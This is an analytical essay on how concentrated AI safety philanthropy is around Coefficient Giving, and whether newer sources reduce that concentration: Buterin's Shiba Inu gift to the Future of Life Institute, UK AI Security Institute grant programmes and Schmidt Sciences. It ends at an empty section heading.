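# Does new money reduce AI safety's dependence on a few funders?

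## How concentrated AI safety funding is, and how to tell whether that is changing

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. It includes technical research, policy work and training people to do both. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Non-profits that depend on donations do much of the rest, and most of those donations come through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient recommends grants in about a dozen causes. Its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

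The other philanthropic funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, and the donors keep their money until they give it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a grant process for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, using part-time evaluators. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic research.

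Since 2021, several new sources of money have raised hopes that AI safety will depend less on a few funders. They include a very large cryptocurrency gift, government research programmes, a joint fund set up by AI companies and, more recently, the fortunes that staff and investors have made from those companies. Judging whether any of them makes the field less dependent requires knowing how dependent it was before.

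### Why one large funder is a risk

If an AI safety group has only one possible funder, the doubts of one or two people there can be enough to close it. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking reported in September 2026, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient made the change for speed, and it approved $10 million towards a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman just 12 days after the first conversation. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors and argued in July 2026 for building more funders of Coefficient's size, recalled strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.

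When one funder dominates a field, its blind spots also become the field's. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its former name, Coefficient Giving conceded that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It said it was glad that AISTOF had funded some of that work in the meantime. Once Coefficient acted on that view, its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

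The donors' preferences also affect which work gets funded. In 2024 Good Ventures dropped a handful of sub-causes and declined to fund research on whether digital minds could have moral status, which Coefficient's staff had wanted to explore. By October 2025 it was willing to consider the subject again, but in the meantime anyone working on it had to look elsewhere for funding.

Funding can also disappear suddenly, as it did with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's team resigned when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their letter, in which they wrote of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Lewars points out that the damage was severe even though FTX was a fairly small part of its philanthropic circle at the time.

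### The 2025 baseline

The most complete public count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that itself hosts small AI safety grants. These are its figures for 2025 as of 1 November 2026, with each funder's share calculated from them.

| Funder | 2025 grants ($ million) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.522 |
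| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| AISTOF | about 15 | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | under 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 0.541 |

Coefficient, the largest funder, accounts for $409 million of the $566.2 million total, or about 72%. The effective number of funders also takes the smaller funders into account. It is one divided by the sum of each funder's squared share, and it gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For the eight funders listed, it is 1 ÷ 0.541, or about 1.85. If two separate organisations had each given half of Coefficient's $409 million, the effective number would have been about 3.6, with no new money.

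The figures are rough: Manifund calls many of them best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice, as when AISTOF makes grants through Manifund. The Coefficient entry combines a fund for AI ($324.3 million) with a fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million), and it leaves out unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving reports a lower total, $351 million, for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Using that total lowers the largest share to 69% and raises the effective number to 2.0. The SFF entry is slightly too high, because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes only about 86% of the money to AI. Counting only that portion raises Coefficient's share to about 73%. The table also omits governments and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose roughly $7 million of grants in 2025 would barely change the results.

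In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". It also said that Good Ventures is a poor fit for some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. More generally, a donor's identity matters in policy work, so a right-of-centre group benefits from donors known to be right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.

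Coefficient also wrote that it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gave no calculation, and the post was an appeal for donors, so the multiple is probably overstated. The reasoning behind it is sounder: a donor who can fund work that Good Ventures can't will find good projects that nobody has funded yet.

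### Why new money need not lower the share

Adding donors may not reduce concentration, because the largest funder is growing as well. Coefficient's AI commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. New funders have been slower to grow. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, on the forum LessWrong, noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

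Outside money can cause some of Coefficient Giving's growth. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. Suppose a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million elsewhere. Good Ventures can then give at most $2 million, for a budget of $4 million. If a new donor gives $1 million, Good Ventures can give up to $3 million. If it does, the budget grows to $6 million, and Good Ventures still supplies half.

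If Good Ventures' share of a group's funding is capped at *c*, Good Ventures can give *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars for each dollar from elsewhere. That is one dollar at a cap of 50%, and 50 cents at a cap of one third. Outside money raises Good Ventures' giving only if the cap is limiting that giving and Coefficient wants to give more. If the new donor leaves, a group that keeps to the cap must also give up the Good Ventures money that the donor's gift allowed.

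The new donor in the example made the group less dependent by one measure but not the other. Good Ventures' share of the group's funding did not fall, but if Good Ventures stopped giving, the group would have $3 million left instead of $2 million.

For the field as a whole, new money reduces dependence a bit more easily, because Coefficient's starting share is well above half. If a new and unconnected donor had added $100 million in 2025, that share would have fallen from 72% to 61%. If each of those dollars had led Good Ventures to give another dollar, it would have fallen to 66%. If Coefficient had added $2.60 for each outside dollar, which is plausible given its recent growth, its share would not have fallen at all.

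### The case against more funders

Lewars thinks two Coefficients would be better than one twice the size. The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom can go ahead with a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If one agent has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, *p* is about 16%, and the risk rises to 29% with two agents and about 50% with four.

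Lewars accepts that this is a real problem, particularly in AI safety, but replies that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen peers of Coefficient, never hundreds. But in the model, the risk already exceeds 90% with fifteen agents. His better reply is that funders who compare notes are hardly acting alone. Sharing information is one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose, along with majority votes and a higher bar for anyone who acts alone. Lewars also says that none of their remedies gives the decision to a single party, which isn't quite right. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting the tallest member of the group decide would remove the curse, but they find this rule unattractive because it doesn't guard against that member's own errors.

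Manifund reports that in 2026, SFF staff asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed, but did not give the panel a veto.

The same model also gives a reason to have many funders. If a project has a true value of +1, a lone funder wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, while four independent funders all reject it less than 0.1% of the time. Having several funders is better if most bad grants merely waste money while refusals lose good research, but a single careful funder can help if the worry is projects that do lasting damage, such as a campaign that sets lawmakers against safety rules. A single funder isn't reliably careful, though. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) cited Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI as one that looks terrible in hindsight.

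Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, described a more practical obstacle, the shortage of people who can vet grants. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. New foundations would compete for the same few people. Lewars concedes this, and also that inexperienced funders would make worse grants for a while and that two funders sometimes make large grants to the same group unintentionally. He answers that donors can enlarge existing mid-sized funders, which can recruit from outside the usual circles.

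The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, doubted in the comments that the shortage is so severe. He named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators move millions after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that much of his team's effort goes into finding founders and starting organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications. The first reason he listed for good groups still having funding gaps was that they are trying to diversify, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer than money from within it. If he is right, a second funder with a small staff could do useful work by backing existing groups.

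### Five questions for a new source of money

Only some of the new money that makes the field bigger also makes it less dependent on a few funders. The first thing to check is the size of the new funding, measured in dollars that reach grantees in a given year, because announcements often cover several years or several causes. That amount can then be compared with Coefficient's $351 million to $409 million in 2025.

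For Lewars, the true test of over-concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He declared a conflict of interest, since he runs a donor advisory, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a small global health fund, and he told readers to discount his case accordingly. The test is still useful, and it is hard to pass. For example, the *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of a three-year renewal worth $68 million. Matching that one payment would have taken 38% of what Longview directed to AI safety in 2025, 65% of SFF's total or 76% of Macroscopic's. For Redwood Research, a technical lab, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years, an average of at least $35 million a year, which is about what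 SFF gave in total in 2025. A new majority funder could support a smaller budget, but few funders on the list could rescue more than one or two grantees of this size.

It also matters who chooses the grants. A funder is a separate decision-maker if people other than Coefficient's staff or advisers choose its grants. A donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations adds money but is not a separate decision-maker.

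What the money may pay for also matters. A university research grant won't keep a policy group open, and a foundation can't give to a political campaign, however rich it is.

The last question is whether funders share exposure, meaning that their wealth depends on the same assets and can shrink together. Even funders that choose grants independently can have this problem. According to Manifund, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in SFF's main round of 2026 and accounted for $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended. SFF's evaluators are separate from Coefficient's staff, but a fall in Moskovitz's fortune would now affect the grantees of both.

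## Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for controls on powerful technologies, above all AI, and makes grants to other groups. Its best-known work is an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in advanced AI development. The letter gathered over 33,000 signatures, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025). FLI was tiny until 2021, with revenue of $482,000 in 2020, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filings, *Future Of Life Institute*. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a vast quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke.

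### What the coins were worth

*Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports that Buterin was given his Shiba Inu coins by the coin's founder, who used the alias Ryoshi. Ryoshi created Shiba Inu in August 2020 and gave him half of the supply, on the theory that the coin would thrive as long as Buterin didn't sell. In May 2021 Buterin gave more than 50 trillion of the coins, along with some other joke currencies, to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid-19 fund. The donation was worth about $1.2 billion at market prices, but the price of Shiba Inu promptly fell by 33%.

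FLI received a separate batch of coins. The usual figure for its gift, $665.8 million, is their market value. Nobody can sell trillions of thinly traded coins at the quoted price, because large sales drive the price down. The head of one cryptocurrency exchange gave the same warning about CryptoRelief's coins. FLI's 2021 tax filing shows $670.5 million in contributions from all donors and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, which leaves about $547 million.

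Even that was far more than Buterin had expected. In March 2026 he recalled expecting FLI to cash out $10–25 million, and said it had cashed out about $500 million. His figure is almost certainly for FLI alone, rather than for both charities he had given coins to, because FLI's filings show that it ended 2021 with net assets of $537.1 million, having started the year with $2.4 million and spent $16.1 million. The figure may be lower than FLI's year-end assets because he was rounding, or because FLI still held some unsold coins.

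### Where the money went in 2022

FLI held most of this money for little more than a year. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 show that in 2022 it lost $150.8 million on investments, or 28% of its opening assets, and granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations. It finished the year with $11.6 million. The table's figures for later years come from its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

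| Year | Donations received ($ million) | Total spending ($ million) | Grants within that spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | – | 537.1 |
| 2022 | under 0.1 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 4.3 |

FLI's grants in 2022 were on the scale of Coefficient Giving's in 2025, but at least half of the money went to new organisations linked to FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) did not mention those transfers. It put spending on FLI's own activities at $4.4 million and listed a selection of grants, the largest of which was $1.1 million for a conservation group.

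The biggest known recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaker that FLI established in 2022. It is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure and the grant fund Lightcone Commons. Kindora's funder database entry, *Future of Life Institute*, lists a grant of $162,587,667 to establish the foundation. The foundation's 2022 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, records the same sum from related organisations, including $112.6 million in publicly traded securities. Its only grant that year was $10 million to a donor-advised fund, an account from which it can recommend grants later. It ended the year with $147.7 million.

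The same few people ran both organisations. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was also president of the Lightcone Foundation, and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, was its secretary. Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was treasurer, and Jaan Tallinn was the fourth director. The filing listed only one of the four as independent.

A further $25.0 million went to establish the Future of Life Foundation, another affiliate. The two grants add up to $187.6 million, which leaves about $185 million of the 2022 total. All the other grants in Kindora's list, from any year, come to only about $33 million, so at least $150 million has no named recipient there. Some of it may have gone to foreign charities, which need not be named in American tax filings, or into other donor-advised funds. It would be a mistake to count that money either as support for independent AI safety groups or as money that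 FLI's affiliates still hold.

### Who received the 2025 grants

FLI now depends on the Lightcone Foundation, which it created. FLI's accounts show that the foundation supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025, or $45.2 million of $45.4 million. Most donations in 2023 and 2024 arrived as investments instead of cash, which suggests that they came from the same source.

FLI has used this money to grow quickly. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million in 2024. Its grants rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million. It also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, about three times the 2024 figure, and $5.0 million on payroll.

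It is harder to establish how much of that $26.7 million reached groups outside FLI's own network. Kindora wrongly dates the $25.0 million grant to the Future of Life Foundation to 2025, which would leave less than $2 million for everyone else. The grant was meant to establish the foundation, which Cause IQ, another database of non-profits, lists as formed in 2022. Kindora also assigns the $162.6 million Lightcone grant to 2025, a year in which FLI spent less than a third of that sum in total.

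The audited accounts don't name the recipients, so the split remains unknown. Their note on related parties lists grants that FLI received from affiliates but none that it made to them. American accounting rules normally require an organisation to disclose material dealings with affiliates, so the omission is some evidence that most of the money went elsewhere. But the estimate of roughly $7 million for FLI's 2025 grants is only about a quarter of the audited total. If that estimate is a fair count of outside AI safety grants, nearly $20 million went to affiliates or other causes.

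Earlier years aren't a reliable guide. Kindora lists a second grant to the Lightcone Foundation, of $6.5 million, that appears in neither Lightcone's 2022 filing nor FLI's 2024 filing, so it probably dates from 2023. It would have made up most of the $9.2 million FLI granted that year. In 2024, almost all of FLI's grant money went to unrelated groups. Siviq's copy of the filing shows only $169,000 for an affiliate, the conservation group Wise Ancestors. The larger grants included $1.5 million to an association for safe and ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk. FLI also funded research on the consequences of nuclear war, so even its outside grants are not all for AI safety.

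### How much dependence the gift removes

Even if all $26.7 million went to independent AI safety groups, adding it to the 2025 funding table would lower Coefficient's share from 72% to 69% and raise the effective number of funders from 1.85 to about 2.0. The change would be real but small for a gift with a headline value of $665.8 million. FLI has spread the money over many years and spends a good part of it on its own campaigns.

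FLI's accounts may still understate what independent groups have received from the gift. Its 2023 report lists recommended grants of $1.9 million to the technical research group FAR AI, $1.4 million to the Alignment Research Center's team for testing AI models, and $500,000 to Redwood Research. The sixteen grant amounts that can be read in the report total $8.6 million. If $6.5 million of FLI's $9.2 million in grants that year did go to the Lightcone Foundation, FLI can't have paid for all of these itself. A donor-advised fund such as the one Lightcone set up in 2022 is a likely source for the rest.

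Grants of this size can keep a small organisation going. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, was listed for $769,000 in general support, which can pay for salaries and rent. Replacing Coefficient's funding at a large grantee would take much more money. Coefficient's October 2026 payment to Epoch AI alone equalled 85% of FLI's grants for 2025.

The Lightcone Foundation could fund a rescue from its reserves, but FLI already relies on them. At the 2025 rate of $45.2 million a year, the $147.7 million Lightcone held at the end of 2022 would last a little over three years without investment gains or new donations. Lightcone's investments may have grown since, and other affiliates may hold more of Buterin's money. Still, a group that needs support for a decade can't count on FLI to provide it.

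The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does better as a separate decision-maker, because Coefficient's staff do not choose its grants. FLI's *Finances* page describes Buterin as having no formal or informal role in decisions. It also rules out donations from governments, large technology companies and any company building AI, so FLI can criticise AI companies without risking its income. In 2024 FLI convened a panel of experts to assess the safety practices of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

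FLI is less separate from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn, who finances that fund and was an early investor in Anthropic, has served on FLI's board since its founding and has donated to it. FLI says he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. That limits his power over any one decision, but a group that has fallen out with him could reasonably worry about applying to either funder.

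FLI's most distinctive contribution is its freedom to pay for advocacy, although as a charity it can lobby only within limits. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes its support for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed, and a campaign to make companies liable for deepfakes. In 2024 FLI paid one communications firm $1.1 million and the law firm Dentons $439,000 for strategy and lobbying advice. Most of this spending supports FLI's own campaigns, so other advocacy groups become less dependent on Coefficient only if FLI gives them grants.

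The gift is also fairly well protected against the shocks that could hit other funders. FLI would lose nothing if Buterin lost his fortune, and the price of Shiba Inu no longer affects it. But at the end of 2022 the Lightcone Foundation had $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and $18.1 million in hedge funds and private companies, so a general fall in share prices would still hurt it along with Good Ventures. The loss of $150.8 million came in 2022, the year FTX collapsed, so this alternative source of money shrank just as many groups needed one.

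### Buterin's quarrel with FLI

Buterin no longer agrees with much of what the money pays for. On 13 March 2026 he wrote a post on X because people kept linking him to FLI's policy campaigns. He criticised FLI's turn towards political advocacy. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reported that he said his donation did not endorse all of FLI's positions. He also said that giving money does not by itself entitle a donor to take part in an organisation's decisions.

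Buterin's main worry, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy*, was that rules on technology often exempt national security organisations, even though those organisations may pose the risks that the rules are meant to prevent. He gave the example of pandemic leaks from government laboratories. By this argument, a law that restrained private AI developers but exempted the military could make matters worse. But he praised a declaration on keeping AI pro-human that FLI had backed, and its research into preventing AI from concentrating power.

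Aguirre and Tegmark took the opposing view in their letter opening the 2024 report, arguing that voluntary promises by AI companies had proved inadequate and that, without oversight, the pursuit of profit pushes companies to cut corners on safety. If they are right, staying out of politics leaves the companies to police themselves. Buterin's point about exemptions is a serious objection to particular laws but a weaker one to advocacy itself, because advocates can also campaign against the exemptions. FLI already works on military AI, and in 2024 it took part in conferences in Sierra Leone and Austria that built support for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

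FLI has kept its funding despite the quarrel. A charity that relied on annual donations from Buterin might have had to drop its campaigns or lay off staff, but FLI could carry on because he had attached no conditions to his 2021 gift. As a result, he can't correct the organisation if it goes wrong, and neither can the groups it funds. Control has passed from one donor to a handful of directors, several of whom have sat on the boards of both FLI and the foundation that finances it. The directors can't assume that Buterin will replace the money once they have spent it.

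## Research grants from governments and Schmidt Sciences

A government can renew its research budget every year, whereas the Future of Life Institute depends on a single gift. Much of Britain's public money for AI safety passes through the UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that also tests AI companies' models. Its grants and the AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, mostly pay for fixed-length research projects, and many recipients work at universities.

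### The British grant programmes

The institute has run three grant programmes.

| Programme | Grant size | Who could apply | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | up to £200,000 | universities, businesses, non-profits | 20 | at most £4 million |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | universities, non-profits | not listed | not stated |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | universities, non-profits, companies | 60 | £27 million |

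The Systemic Safety Grants, first announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, pay for research on protecting hospitals, courts, transport and other systems that now use AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. Universities took part in 17 of the 20 funded projects, and no specialist AI safety non-profit led any of them. Several projects, including ones on smart wearables and synthetic data for self-driving cars, have little to do with catastrophic risk, so only part of the £4 million counts as AI safety funding under the definition used for the 2025 baseline.

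The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 for research on AI security, including cyber-attacks and misuse. The UK AI Security Institute asks for research that would not happen without the money, but its *Grants* page lists neither the total budget nor the winners.

The Alignment Project is much larger. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend and on controlling systems that don't. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million.

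### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute's researchers judged short initial proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and the institute shortlisted 101 teams.

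Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its plan and budget with one of those researchers, known as a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel because they might have favoured teams they had helped. About 7% of all applicants and nearly 60% of shortlisted teams won a grant, so the institute's own staff rejected most applicants at the first stage.

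The 60 winning projects are in eight countries and would average £450,000 each if they shared the whole £27 million. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post written at the launch, called the research agenda surprisingly theoretical, and several winners fit that description. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using economic theory to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way of training AI whose results should be easier to predict. Ben Van Roy, also a professor at Stanford, will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

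Grants like these bring established scientists into AI safety. They do little for existing non-profits that depend on Coefficient Giving, because the money goes to researchers such as a Yale professor, whose lab was never likely to close if Coefficient withdrew.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is an exception. It won a grant to develop an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses and has as little tendency as possible to act on its own. When LawZero launched in 2025, it named Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences among its donors, so the British grant added to several existing sources of money. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though the institute's rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

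### Public and private money in the pool

The British government has not published its own contribution to the £27 million. Its February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives a figure for only one partner, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. That is 21% of the total and almost half of the £12 million added that month.

The other company partners are Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Public partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research funders. The philanthropic partners include Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, but not Coefficient Giving. A few venture investors have also joined.

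Subtracting OpenAI's money leaves £21.4 million, and the public share must be lower than that because the other private partners also contributed. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the launch offer included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and it is unclear whether the headline total includes them. Instead of a grant, companies that applied could receive investment in exchange for shares.

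The fund makes little difference to the concentration figures. Adding all $36 million to the 2025 funding table as if it came from one new funder would lower Coefficient's share from 72% to 68% and raise the effective number of funders to about 2.1. This overstates the effect, because Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF are already in the table and the projects can run for up to two years. If the money were spread evenly over two years, Coefficient's share would be 70%.

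### The second round

In February 2026 the UK government and its AI Security Institute both said that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. By August the institute had posted a notice on the project's website saying that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason. Unsuccessful first-round applicants had been free to revise their proposals for the second round, but now had no date to work towards.

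Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist when the project began, now leads a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving described its $160 million grant to Resolution as its largest for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. The guaranteed part is three times the size of the Alignment Project.

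Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first, though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later. Irving has moved from a fund with 16 backers to an organisation with one. Resolution will also use some of Coefficient's money to make grants, so other alignment researchers may come to depend on Coefficient indirectly.

A single large funder is probably attractive partly because it can move quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Britain's Alignment Project opened in July 2025, planned to announce its decisions to applicants in November and named the winners in February. But it had the advantage of being an open competition with outside reviewers, which matters most for researchers who don't already know a grantmaker.

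### Other public programmes

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the partners in the Alignment Project, announced £59 million over several years for a separate programme, Safeguarded AI. This is more than twice the Alignment Project's total. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to show that software will behave as specified. The funding is valuable to mathematicians and computer scientists, but a group that trains new researchers or briefs lawmakers would have little to apply for.

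In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute. That averages C$10 million a year for everything the institute does, and only some of it can go to outside researchers.

The US National Science Foundation announced its $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which helped to pay for it. The agency ran the competition, so researchers could apply to a different decision-maker. But counting all the programme's grants as public money would make the field look less dependent on Good Ventures, its dominant donor, than it was.

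### Schmidt Sciences' programme

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. Its first AI safety awards, which it announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), went to 27 projects and averaged $370,000. The winners included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The range of winners suggests that the foundation isn't simply copying Coefficient's choices.

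In April 2025, Schmidt Sciences issued a second call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), for research on models that use extra computing power while working out an answer. Grants remained fairly small. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 from the 2025 awards to study whether language models reason their way towards conclusions they already favour.

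The more ambitious 2026 call let applicants ask for up to $1 million, or for $1–5 million in a higher tier, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger proposals. Applications closed in May and decisions were due in the summer, but the foundation does not appear to have published the winners yet. Its AI2050 fellowships, which went to 28 researchers in 2026 according to the European research network ELLIS, are a separate programme.

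Without that list, we cannot know how much the programme has grown. If Schmidt Sciences made ten awards of $5 million each over three years, it would spend about $17 million a year, well above the $10 million recorded for 2025. That would still be less than 2% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

### Why project grants rarely replace core support

The Alignment Project's grants are much narrower than core support, which can also fund an organisation between projects. The grants cover the full cost of staff who work directly on the project, but they cover overheads such as rent and accounting only where these support it. Projects could generally last 6 to 24 months, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects the institute funded directly.

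The institute also pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A non-profit with a one-year grant of £600,000 would typically have to spend about £50,000 before receiving anything. A university can easily absorb that, but a small charity needs reserves, which it may well have built up with Coefficient's money. In that case the public grant adds to the charity's income, but the charity still needs Coefficient.

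Schmidt Sciences doesn't fill this gap, because its 2026 call limits indirect costs (general expenses such as administration) to 10%. A non-profit that spends more than that on its office and managers has to cover the difference from other sources.

The grants are also too small to replace a large grantee's main funding. Coefficient's staff recommended $35 million or more a year for Redwood Research. Matching that for one year would take almost the entire Alignment Project fund. At that rate, the largest standard British grant, £1 million, would last about two weeks, and a $5 million award from Schmidt Sciences would last less than two months.

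Smaller teams could benefit more from these grants. An average Alignment Project grant could employ a handful of researchers for a year, and recipients may combine it with money from other funders. FAR AI already has several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. If one of them left, FAR AI would still have the others. But Schmidt Sciences would struggle to become the majority funder, because even if it had given FAR AI all $10 million of its 2025 grants, that would have been only a third of the total.

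Neither programme funds advocacy. The Alignment Project accepts policy research that fits its priorities but forbids spending on lobbying, whether by staff or an outside firm. It also excludes training and development, which rules out much of the work of groups that prepare people for AI safety careers. Schmidt Sciences' call covers only technical research. A campaign for stricter AI laws would need other funders, as would most groups that Good Ventures avoids for political reasons.

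### Who decides

Coefficient's staff don't choose the British grants, and most of the people who do are civil servants or outside experts. However, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, a major Coefficient grantee, is on the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus. That is a much weaker connection than if Coefficient chose the grants itself.

The companies in the pool are a bigger concern, because they build the systems under study. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence selection and only funded more of the projects that had already passed review. This is believable for the first round, since OpenAI joined late. If the institute ran another round under the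 same rules, OpenAI could help score applications from the start.

At Schmidt Sciences, staff and external reviewers evaluate the proposals. But the programme's advisory board includes AISTOF's fund manager and a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to a copy of the programme's details on the grant listings site Granted AI. This doesn't mean that they choose who gets funded, but a researcher whose ideas Coefficient has rejected can't be sure that Schmidt Sciences will judge them completely independently.

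### Political risk and shared exposure

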